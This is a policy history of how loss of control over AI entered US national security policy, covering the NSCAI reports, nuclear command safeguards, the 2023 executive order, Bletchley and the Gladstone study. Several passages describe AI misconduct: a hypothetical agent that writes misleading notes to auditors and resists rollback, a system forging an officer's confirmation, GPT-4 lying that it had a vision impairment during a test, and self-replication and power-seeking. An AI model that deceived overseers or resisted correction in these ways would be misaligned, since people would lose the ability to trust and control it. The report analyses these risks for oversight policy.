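In April 2023 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill to deny money to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress instead passed a statement of policy, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statement lists three safeguards: the way weapons function, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of positive human action. It contains no ban on funding, no test and no penalty. The advocacy group Encode, which worked on the provision, called it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The 2022 review came earlier, but it was an administration's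 policy, which a later administration could drop without asking Congress. The 2025 act's clause on validating messages would apply to the system that forges an officer's confirmation, since that system compromises a safeguard whether or not anyone told it to. A Senate defence bill for fiscal year 2027 also deals with the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch, according to a summary by the legislative tracker PolicyRisk.

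The Commission had expected trouble from Russia and China, but both moved some way towards its position. In November 2024, President Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The association counts commitments from all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty. However, it found no agreed definitions and, as of July 2026, no active talks among the major powers on putting the principle into practice.

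No government has made it binding by treaty either. The conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, three months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired. In November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) said that governments find it fairly easy to disavow launch by algorithm but have not formally renounced it. It sees a greater risk in the way militaries absorb AI into their training, doctrine and routines, and holds that the military consequences of AI "run through organizations" more than through what any single model can do. This explains well how people come to rely on a machine's warnings, but it fits less well with a system that acts against its operators, because there the abilities of the individual model matter a great deal.

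In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts raised a danger closer to that. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported their warning that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The 2024 affirmation would help little in that case, because the leaders would still control the decision but would not know what had happened.

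Later that month the two governments took up the kind of dialogue the Commission had recommended in 2021. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares their accounts of the Trump–Xi meeting at the White House. In its account, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting this to nuclear weapons. The United States, in its own, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

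The Commission had wanted military, diplomatic and security officials at the talks, but the American proposal came through the Treasury. Lonergan notes that the arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and she treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. An incident channel would at least let one government tell the other that an AI system had acted without orders, though the other would have to decide within minutes whether to believe it.

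## General AI in the final report, and why loss of control was left out

A robot boat or a message system can cause a catastrophe without being very intelligent. The Commission discussed much more capable AI separately, in a paragraph near the front of the final report under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The paragraph comes last in a survey of AI research, after entries on human-machine teamwork, new learning methods, small efficient chips and common-sense reasoning. The commissioners expected more general AI to have an enormous effect on security and wanted the United States to work towards it, but they named no danger from the systems themselves.

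### The paragraph on general AI

The full paragraph appears in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* of January 2021. The March edition on NSCAI's website has the same heading and opening sentence. The paragraph is quoted here from the draft, so its forecast about timing should be dated to January.

The commissioners began with human abilities that AI still lacked. People learn "without explicit supervised signals", meaning that nobody has to label each example for them. They carry skills from one task to another and reason with a large store of common sense. The commissioners wrote that some researchers used "artificial general intelligence" for the goal of taking AI beyond narrow expertise. Those researchers disagreed about whether this would happen through specific breakthroughs that brought human-like abilities or through continued work to make AI more general along one or more dimensions of skill.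 Either way, it would need significant progress in all the areas the survey covered.

According to the final report, more general AI would have "an enormous impact economically, socially, and in terms of security". The report described breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but said the country "should not shy away from studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" systems with more human-like capabilities.

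The commissioners allowed that general AI might arrive gradually, without any particular breakthrough, but they gave a date only for breakthroughs. If it does arrive gradually, there is no single event to wait for and each year's systems are somewhat more general than the last, yet an official who reads "decades away" has no reason to check again in three years.

The footnote on efforts to build general AI cites two popular web articles, one ranking the "Top 4" companies in the race towards it and the other listing nine companies doing "exceptional work". These are thin sources for something that might have an enormous effect on national security.

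The entry just before, on common sense, describes systems that could model the "purpose, intentions, and behavior of people" and work out the probable consequences of an action. The commissioners expected this research to make AI easier to explain and less biased, and so to make "these more general AI technologies" more trustworthy. That may be true of systems that fail through ignorance, like the White House's robot with the wet mop. But the spare-parts agent could use common sense to predict which of its notes an auditor will believe and when an engineer is likely to roll it back.

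### What a word search finds

The final report is long, and NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* lists a technical glossary, draft legislation and a funding table among the report's appendices. The search below covers only the parts where loss of control would most naturally come up, so it could have missed a stray mention in the action plans or the glossary. "The five terms" are "alignment", "misalignment", "loss of control", "superintelligence" and "unintended".

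| Text | Words sought | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Opening chapter, March 2021: main text and footnotes, without the fold-out paragraphs | The five terms | None |
| General-AI paragraph, January draft | The five terms, plus "risk", "danger" and "safety" | None |
| Introduction, January draft, pages 3 to 7 | The five terms | None |
| Chapter 4 on weapons, March 2021, with endnotes | "Misalignment", "reward", "objective function", "loss of control", "uncontrollable" | "Loss of control" once, about weapons spreading to unauthorised users; "uncontrollable" once, about escalation |
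| The same chapter, pages 89 to 98 | "Unintended" | Four, about military engagements, escalation (twice) and nuclear conflict |
| Chapter 7 on testing: official summary and January draft | "Reward", "objective", "align" | None |
| *Key Considerations*, April 2021, the long version of an appendix | "Align", "reward hacking", "objectives", "loss of control" | "Aligning" with American values and the law; reward hacking as an unintentional failure; badly specified objectives; "loss of control" only in the title of Danzig's paper |

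In the weapons chapter, the commissioners used "unintended" to describe a battle or a war, not an aim that a system has picked up in training. Only the technical guide uses the word in the latter sense.

Even there, the discussion of values has little to do with the spare-parts agent. To show why agencies need to align systems with values, Horvitz and colleagues used the example of a Pentagon health model that identifies service members who may soon be ineligible to serve, and warned that such tools can treat people unfairly. They also mentioned software for evaluations and promotions, which might reinforce old biases. These are real problems, but an agency could solve them without asking whether a system pursues the goal its makers intended.

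In the chapters where the Commission described threats and recommended actions to agencies, the texts in the table do not treat misalignment as a danger, and the one paragraph on general AI mentions no dangers. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than total silence.

### The forecast, and what the Commission made of GPT-3

The simplest explanation is that the commissioners thought general AI was too far off to matter. The draft says as much, and this was an ordinary opinion in 2021. The White House council had written much the same in 2016. The commissioners' work may also have made it hard for them to worry about machines that are too capable. They had spent two years on a government that lagged behind business even in basic office automation. Early adopters had taught them that using AI is "a slog even after the science is settled", and that many of the most important effects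 would come from algorithms that already existed, some of them more than ten years old.

But two pages before the forecast, the commissioners warned, "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult". As an example, they wrote that five years earlier, few people would have predicted systems that write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The footnote cites the paper on GPT-3, the text generator that the AI company OpenAI had introduced in 2020. The one forecasting error the commissioners described was therefore expecting too little progress. They also saw "no AI slowdown in sight". Having been surprised by fast progress, they ought to have given more weight to early dates, but they gave a single late one.

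The commissioners may also have missed the most relevant part of the GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". A few-shot learner can take on a new task after seeing a handful of examples, with no further training. GPT-3 learned to do this by predicting the next word in ordinary, unlabelled text. Learning without labels and carrying skills from task to task were two of the three abilities that they regarded as distinctively human. Yet the draft cites GPT-3 only for its prose and for writing code from a verbal description, and the paragraph on general AI doesn't mention it.

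The commissioners took a reasonable position in an unsettled debate. GPT-3 was bad at reasoning and basic facts, and many experts thought larger versions would not fix this. The draft cites one of them, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who argued for combining neural networks with older methods based on symbols.

The larger problem is that this explanation accounts for a lack of urgency about loss of control, but not for its omission. If general AI was decades away, the country could put off both building it and taking precautions, but the commissioners wanted work on building it to start.

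### The mandate and the rival

Because Congress had asked the Commission about defence, one might expect it to leave speculative machines to scientists, and the wording of the law partly supports this. The law told the Commission to study the risks in American and foreign "advances in military employment" of AI, including the law of armed conflict and "escalation dynamics", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. Chapter 4 covers nearly the same topics.

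But the same law also covered ethics and the future evolution of AI, and the Commission went beyond defence when a subject interested it. It wrote about immigration, patents and university research. When the pandemic came, it launched special projects on AI and disease and published a series of white papers, for which the Future of Life Institute and its two partners praised it in their 2020 comment. It could also have included a paragraph on control. Nor does the mandate excuse leaving out military systems that pursue the wrong goal, which fall squarely within defence.

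The Commission's fears better explain the omission. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summarized the main message of the report's 700-odd pages as a warning that the government needs to field AI quickly or risk losing the next big war. The January draft warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI superpower within ten years, and that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation". It also quoted the basketball coach John Wooden on being quick without hurrying, but the harm the commissioners saw in hurrying was that Americans might lose confidence in AI's benefits.

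The Commission stated its fears most clearly in September 2020, when Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths, testified to a House subcommittee. They called China a "pacing competitor", one whose progress sets the standard to beat. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) wrote that their concern went beyond bias and "the unknown reliability of AI-enabled systems" to AI that works dependably and just as its designers planned, "but for terrible purposes".

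This sorts harmful AI into systems that work badly and systems that work well for bad people. The spare-parts agent fits neither category. It is reliable and belongs to the US Air Force, and its purpose is harmful only because somebody chose the wrong number for it to reduce. Anyone using these two categories will treat the agent as unreliable and recommend more testing, which is roughly what the Commission did with reward hacking.

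The Commission could have addressed loss of control despite its fear of China. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it argued that competition could push countries to field untested weapons that leave little time for human oversight. The same argument applies to general AI, arguably more strongly, but the Commission didn't make it.

Some later evidence suggests that the fear of China mattered independently of the forecast. Schmidt went on to chair the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that several of the Commission's staff also joined. By January 2025 that circle no longer thought general AI was remote. In a memo on AGI, SCSP (2025) counted China's national programmes that openly aimed to build it and asked which government was better organised to benefit when it arrived. It mentioned that one of the Chinese institutes is dedicated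 to "safe and controllable AGI" as part of its case that China was well organised. The memo can't prove what people thought in 2021, but it does suggest that this circle could change its mind about when general AI would come and still ask mainly who would get there first.

### Tools, and failures that nobody had seen

The January draft opens with the prediction that AI technologies will be "the most powerful tools in generations". A few pages later, it describes them as "tools of first resort" for hostile states. Calling AI a tool assumes that it has a user, and that any harm it does is either intended by the user or caused by a defect. The testimony divided harms the same way, and the wording and that division probably reinforced each other. In Chapter 7, NSCAI made "the continued centrality of human judgment" a guiding principle for every national security use of AI.

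The commissioners did recognize, however, that AI can act on its own. The March version of the opening chapter counts as AI any technology that "may learn and act autonomously", whether as a software agent or as a robot. The draft introduction describes computers that perform tasks "based on parameters that humans do not explicitly program" and act at unprecedented speed. This led the commissioners to ask which choices to delegate to intelligent machines, in what circumstances and for what reasons. This assumes that people do the delegating and can take the choice back. So the idea of AI as a tool probably did have some effect, mainly by making it seem obvious that whoever assigns a task can also cancel it.

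Loss of control may also have been left out because nobody could point to a disaster it had caused. In 2020 the best-known examples of reward hacking came from games, simulations and thought experiments. The defence system that locks people out of their own network was hypothetical. Danny Hillis had described self-preserving behaviour in systems he had built, but one engineer's anecdote would not have persuaded Congress. The Commission had photographs and casualties to illustrate the dangers it did stress. The draft cites the drones that Azerbaijan used against Armenia in October 2020, Russian ground robots in Syria, and video-faking software that anyone could download.

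The lack of cases is a weaker explanation of what the commissioners themselves believed, because they wrote at length about things nobody had seen. The draft imagines an attack by machines that make "thousands of maneuvers per second" at hypersonic speed, with AI directing them in every domain at once. Chapter 4 deals with AI systems that authorise nuclear strikes. In the introduction, the commissioners described their role as warning in advance. They wrote that the AI revolution "is not a strategic surprise", and that a commission that reports in time can warn of dangers instead of having to "explain why previous warnings were ignored". By that standard, the lack of cases was a reason to look harder at loss of control, though it may well have made it harder to persuade others that the subject mattered.

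### Consensus and the risk of ridicule

Work wanted unanimity, which could have kept out a worry that only a few members shared. When the Commission approved the report, Schmidt told reporters that its steps represented "not just our consensus" but the distilled views of hundreds of experts, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

Ylli Bajraktari, who ran the Commission's staff, wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that they met anyone working on AI who would make time for them. He reported that nearly all of their hundreds of partners agreed that AI is enormously powerful, that the country urgently needs to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. These points are compatible with any view on loss of control.

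The staff also heard concern that AI, "like any technology", could create new challenges and make existing ones worse. Schmidt and his fellow witnesses had used almost the same wording in Congress six months earlier. Bajraktari wrote that the staff took these concerns seriously, and there is no reason to doubt it, though his letter doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". But the comparison leaves out a difference that matters for loss of control. Unlike most technologies, an AI system can have an objective, and so a reason to get in the way of someone who wants to change that objective.

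The need for consensus could explain the omission of loss of control only if somebody had raised the concern. By NSCAI's own count, the Commission deliberated in public for about 15 hours over five sessions, and a good deal more took place in private. Members could also dissociate themselves from parts of the report without blocking it. VentureBeat reported that Andrew Moore and Eric Horvitz abstained on Chapters 2 and 11, which cover the foundations of future defence and ways to accelerate innovation. Both men worked for companies that sell computing to the government, so a conflict of interest seems a likelier reason than a disagreement about AI. Still, a commissioner who cared a great deal about misalignment could have abstained too. The Commission was also willing to take controversial positions, such as rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons.

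One piece of evidence fits the consensus explanation well. Reward hacking appears in the guide that Horvitz's four-member ethics group produced but not in the summary of the chapter based on it. We would expect this if the idea had to get past 15 people, but also if an editor were cutting technical terms for busy readers. The texts do not show which happened.

The explanation with the least direct evidence is that the commissioners feared sounding like science fiction, though people in AI safety may find it the most natural. The climate was certainly unfriendly, since CNAS and the Chamber of Commerce had both dismissed talk of rogue machines. The commissioners insisted that their assessment was "rooted in a realistic understanding" of AI. They also needed Congress to spend a lot of money, which gave them good reason to avoid looking fanciful.

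Embarrassment is a poor explanation for leaving "objective" out of a chapter on testing, though it might explain why a defence commission would avoid the word "superintelligence". The final report used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paragraph the commissioners could have dropped. The Pentagon board that Schmidt chaired had already conceded in print that worries about disobedient AI were not unreasonable. Misalignment can also be described without sounding like science fiction, for example as "badly specified objectives", and the guide used very similar wording.

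### What the commissioners and staff knew

Ignorance is the weakest explanation for the omission. More than ten years earlier, Horvitz had convened a scientific panel that discussed loss of control. In 2020 the Commission received a joint comment that explicitly raised misalignment, and in July of that year the Commission itself published a definition of reward hacking.

The staff had been following general AI too, by their own account. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) called it a topic that "many on our team have been tracking since our early days" with the Commission. If that is right, the executive director and some of his staff were following the subject when the draft put breakthroughs decades away. But they wrote this in 2024, when AGI was widely discussed in Washington, and may have remembered their interest as starting earlier than it did.

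The recollection is also about AGI, not loss of control. The 2024 paper predicted that AGI would come from larger models, combinations of new techniques, and better chips, networks and energy supplies. One of the techniques it listed was open-ended learning, in which a system keeps learning without human direction and improves itself with "unbounded capacity". The paper described this as an exciting match to the way people learn. It also listed Constitutional AI, an alignment technique that trains a model to follow a written set of values with feedback from other AI, as one more step towards AGI, alongside memory and planning. Four years after the Commission's draft, former staff members could put a self-improving machine and a method for keeping machines aligned on the same list without connecting them.

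Horvitz's panel had come away sceptical. Jason Matheny, who sat on the ethics group with him, brought a checklist about leaks and rivals. Bajraktari has recalled an interest in AGI. Schmidt, who would write about superintelligence in 2025, spoke to Congress in 2020 about AI being used for terrible purposes. None of this explains why loss of control was left out. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that several people at the commission knew the idea, but nobody thought it urgent enough to press, and everyone saw China as the more urgent concern.

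### Sound priorities or a failure of foresight

The case for the Commission starts with the government's condition in 2021, when it couldn't hire enough people who understood AI and lacked suitable test ranges and agreed standards. An agency with those problems can't control any AI system, simple or advanced. By September 2020 the commissioners had already made more than 80 recommendations. Most of what they asked for later, in talent, testing and technical leadership, is also what a government would need to oversee far more capable AI.

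It is not clear what the Commission could usefully have added about loss of control. In 2021 nobody had a reliable test for whether a system would resist correction, and few researchers were working on the problem. Experts outside the Commission had similar priorities. In the week the report came out, a moderator asked Helen Toner about the risks of military competition in AI. She started with the spread of AI-enabled weapons and gave autonomous drones as the obvious example, according to *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*. A warning about runaway machines might also have led policymakers to take the report less seriously. The report had a lasting influence on policy and on the choice of officials who carried it out, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

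One can make the case against the Commission almost entirely from its own words. In NSCAI's *Executive Summary*, it "humbly acknowledges how much remains to be discovered about AI". It thought general AI would have an enormous impact, and its own example showed that forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and that by the time they know enough, that room has often gone. They meant this as an argument for moving fast against China, but it is at least as good an argument for studying how to control general AI before anyone can prove the need.

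Others were drawing that conclusion at the time. Transformer notes that researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left the company to found Anthropic. By November 2024, less than four years after the Commission's estimate of "decades away", Bajraktari and his co-authors were citing Sam Altman's view that AGI could come as soon as 2025 and Dario Amodei's suggestion of 2026 or 2027. Both men run companies that gain from such predictions, but the gap between their dates and the Commission's estimate is very large.

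A rough calculation suggests that research on controlling general AI could be worth funding even for someone who thinks general AI is probably "decades away". Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion, there is a 10% chance that general AI arrives in that time, and the research would then lower the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. The programme has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of preventing a disaster, so it pays for itself if the disaster would cost more than $1 trillion, about 4% of American GDP in 2021. If the chance of early arrival is only 1%, the disaster would have to cost more than $10 trillion, which is still less than half of that year's GDP.

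The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed reduction of one percentage point, which is a guess. In 2021 nobody could show that $1 billion of research would reduce the danger at all, and with a small enough guess the research would not be worth its cost. Similar arithmetic can justify spending to prevent almost any remote catastrophe, but general AI differed from an arbitrary example because the Commission was recommending that the country try to build it.

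That seems to me to be where the defence of the Commission gives out.

 

The final report urged the country to pursue human-like machines without mentioning research on keeping them under human control. Limited attention is a good reason for not writing a chapter on loss of control, since the chapters on weapons and testing already had enough to cover with the systems of 2021, but it doesn't justify leaving out even a brief mention. The federal research plan of 2016 had already listed research on control as a priority, under the name "value alignment".

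## How loss of control entered US security policy, 2022–2024

In October 2022, nineteen months after the Commission reported, the US State Department commissioned a study of the risks from "weaponized and misaligned AI". beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes the contractor, a small firm called Gladstone AI, describing the job in those words, though the contract itself may have used plainer ones. Still, at least one office in Washington was paying for advice on misalignment a month before ChatGPT came out. By the end of 2024, a presidential order, an international declaration and a national security memorandum had mentioned the same worry, usually as one item in a list.

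### Accidents and specification, 2021 to early 2023

In 2021 the Washington analysts closest to the subject worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Helen Toner was director of strategy. That July, in *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned that machine learning is powerful but "profoundly fragile", and that even the most advanced tools can fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around them. In one scenario, Chinese radar picks up American interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. The Commission had described the same danger in its chapters on testing and weapons, and *AI Accidents* added cars, hospitals and power plants.

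The same year, CSET published a series of short introductions to AI safety, which sorted the field's problems into robustness, assurance and specification. Its December 2021 brief on specification, which is close to alignment, defined it as the task of telling a machine-learning system exactly what its designers want. That is fairly easy when the system has to pick out the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light, and hard when the designers' intentions are too subtle to write down as mathematics. The Air Force faced a specification problem when it chose an objective for the spare-parts agent.

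The definition treats the instruction as the source of the problem, so it fits the spare-parts agent better than the convoy planner, whose designers chose the right weights but got a system that behaved as if it had different ones. Still, it gave policy readers a way to think about a system that does the wrong thing by following its instructions exactly.

At the start of 2023, federal guidance was still about faulty systems. On 26 January the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that organisations have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results don't match their intended use. A day earlier the Pentagon had reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, adding its five AI principles, including "governable". The off switch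 that the Defense Innovation Board argued about in 2019 had become ordinary guidance, and both NIST and the Pentagon assumed it would work.

### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Commission had cited GPT-3 mainly for its writing. GPT-4 could also write working programs and pass exams meant for lawyers, and anyone with an internet connection could try it. This did more to bring loss of control into policy debate than any argument about when advanced AI would arrive, because senators who doubted the forecasts could test the model themselves.

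OpenAI released GPT-4 with an account of its safety tests, including one by the team that later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and concluded that it could not do so effectively. During the test, though, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal this and answered that it had a vision impairment. The episode is decent evidence that a model will deceive someone when deception helps with the task, but poor evidence that a model could escape by itself, because the testers had helped it. It was also much easier to explain to a committee than reward hacking.

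A week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the first signatories. The letter's first three questions were about propaganda, jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the fourth was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In 2020 the institute had helped write the joint comment to the Commission, which mentioned misalignment in one clause. No laboratory paused, but newspapers were now printing the phrase "loss of control."

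The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and one member of Congress, Ted Lieu. After this, officials could raise the subject without the embarrassment that may have held back the Commission. But the statement didn't explain how AI would cause extinction. It covered both a terrorist using AI to engineer a pathogen and an AI system nobody could stop, so people who cared only about misuse could agree with it.

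The two dangers were just as hard to separate in the Senate. On 16 May Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman did offer one concrete idea about control, which was that the government should license powerful models and test them first. His example of a test was whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of the company's computers.

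At a second hearing on 25 July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spent most of his time on misuse and warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people make biological weapons. Bengio spoke about losing control of misaligned systems. Russell wanted a kill switch that would trigger if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

Altman's example had more success in policy than his licensing proposal. Four days before the second hearing, seven companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for biological risks, cyber capabilities and the capacity to "self-replicate", among other things. A legally binding executive order that autumn also covered self-replication.

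Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, also held nine closed forums on AI between September and December. The eighth covered alignment and doomsday scenarios, and the ninth covered national security. Both took place on 6 December, but with different guests. The bipartisan plan that came out of the forums in May 2024 partly connected the two subjects. In its section on national security, Schumer and three colleagues encouraged committees to define AGI better and to assess how likely it was and how dangerous it would be.

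### The control clause in the 2023 executive order

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", for large general-purpose models that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

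This presidential directive listed loss of control alongside nuclear weapons. In this report's terms, its first two examples are misuse and the third is loss of control through deception. CNAS (2023), whose experts annotated the text, counted all three as potential national security risks.

The clause does not specify who is evading human control. It could cover the spare-parts agent that writes plausible notes to keep auditors away, or a smuggler who uses a model to forge customs papers. The first two examples are about people who use models to do harm, which supports the smuggler reading, but "human control" would be an odd name for a customs check. The drafters probably meant the agent, and may have been content with wording that a sceptical reader could apply to the smuggler instead.

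The same page of definitions has the law's general definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read strictly, this assumes that the agent's failure cannot happen, but a system may learn an objective in training that no human defined. The control clause in effect allowed for the possibility that the general definition could be wrong about a particular model.

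The clause led to a reporting duty. The administration used the Defense Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, to require companies developing such models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last item matches the voluntary commitments of July and Altman's earlier testimony.

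The reporting duty was weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, it covered only tests a company "has conducted", so a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report about that. Second, it applied only to models trained with large amounts of computation. Pending a better rule, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations, which was more than any model was publicly known to have used at the time, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological. The amount of computation is easy to measure before training starts, but it only roughly indicates a model's abilities and doesn't show whether the model deceives anyone.

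The administration also did not give loss of control a programme of its own. Section 4 of the order, on safety and security, has eight subsections. One is entirely about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sets deadlines for studies and for screening the firms that make synthetic DNA. Others cover critical infrastructure, faked images, openly released models and federal data. None is about systems that evade oversight. The last subsection ordered a national security memorandum within 270 days, to cover the government's own uses of AI and the ways "adversaries and other foreign actors" might use AI against the United States. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

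### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, two days after the signing, Britain opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and more than two dozen other governments endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. In its passage on the most capable models, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, the governments agreed that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

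This wording was clearer than the American clause. The governments named misuse and control as the two sources of risk and tied control to alignment, and the word "unintended" excludes people who evade control on purpose, such as smugglers. Accidents, which had dominated American documents since 2019, hardly figure in the sentence, though the governments attributed the risks partly to capabilities that nobody fully understands. The UK government also named both misuse and control in its press release, making control a headline concern at Bletchley, which it had not been in Washington two days earlier.

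The Declaration gave little basis for action. Its signatories put the main responsibility on the companies and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". They did not say what a company should do if it found such an issue. But the summit led to two new institutions. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test models, and Vice President Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, announced an American counterpart inside NIST.

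### The Gladstone report

Gladstone finished its study, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), on 26 February 2024 and released it on 11 March. The study is organised entirely around two dangers, weaponisation and loss of control. According to its cover, the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the government.

The Harris brothers founded the firm, and Mark Beall told VentureBeat that he had been head of AI policy at the Defense Department. They worked for thirteen months and spoke to more than 200 people in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and the leading laboratories. Some of the contacts at the laboratories were informal. This method is good for learning what insiders worry about, which companies rarely publish, but much less useful for learning how likely those worries are to come true. The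 executive summary gives no probability for loss of control and describes the timescale and degree of the risks as "highly uncertain".

Harris and colleagues defined loss of control as a failure of alignment in AGI, in which a system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". That is narrower than this report's definition, since it would exclude an agent that one engineer can't shut down but a larger team can. They argued that it might happen because the laboratories had all said they intended or expected to reach human-level and superhuman AI by the end of the decade or earlier, and competition pushed them to spend on capability at the expense of safety. The Commission had made the same argument in 2021 about armies and autonomous weapons.

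The summary cites two documents, both from laboratories, for its statement that the laboratories take loss of control seriously. They are OpenAI's July 2023 announcement of a research team for controlling superintelligent AI, by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The wider claim about catastrophic risk rests on Gladstone's own earlier survey, Amodei's Senate testimony, a tweet about malware and a mathematical paper, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

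Of the items in that list, the paper comes closest to an argument for why a machine would resist. Suppose the spare-parts agent can accept a rollback, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it, which leaves three others within reach. If the four rewards are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by avoiding the rollback in three cases out of four. If staying in operation keeps 99 outcomes open, the figure is 99 in 100. Most goals are easier to reach if the agent is still running. The result holds for perfect optimisers with randomly chosen goals. Trained systems are not perfect optimisers, and their makers choose the rewards and can reward accepting correction. The result therefore shows why resistance would not be surprising, but not how common it will be.

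Harris and colleagues divided the plan into five lines of effort. The government would put interim safeguards in place within one to three years, prepare for emergencies, and fund research, including research on alignment methods that would still work for AGI. Congress would then create an agency to license AI development and make developers liable under civil and criminal law. Finally, an international agency would monitor compliance, and a regime would control the supply of advanced chips.

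Harris and colleagues set the strictness of the rules using breakout time, an idea borrowed from nuclear policy. Here it means the time somebody would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current best. Their example aims for 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. If training such a model takes 2 × 10^25 operations, spreading them over 18 months (about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds) means that nobody outside the regime could be allowed more than about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. The 2023 order required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, over 200 times as much. A cluster of that capacity, fully used, could do the same training in little more than two days. As training methods become more efficient and need fewer operations, the limit has to fall too.

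Gregory Allen of CSIS told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limits on computing power, and so far it hasn't. Other criticism was about who was behind the report. VentureBeat linked it to a dispute over the influence in Washington of effective altruism, a movement that has put a good deal of money into AI safety. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Gladstone was a four-person firm set up to write such reports and brief officials on AI safety, so it had an interest in officials worrying about the subject. That is a reason to check its claims, though the same could be said of the defence contractors and cloud companies that advised the Commission.

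A more serious weakness was that the plan's main measures were better suited to preventing weaponisation than loss of control. Keeping chips and stolen models away from hostile states would reduce misuse directly, but it would reduce the risk of loss of control only by limiting the number of developers who might make a mistake. The developers most likely to be first to build a system that could escape control were the American laboratories that Gladstone had interviewed. For them the plan relied on licensing and alignment research, and nobody could yet say which test a licence should require. Harris and colleagues conceded that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed expert vetting. Loss of control was a main concern for them and the basis for every proposal, but none of the proposals was binding.

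### The national security memorandum of October 2024

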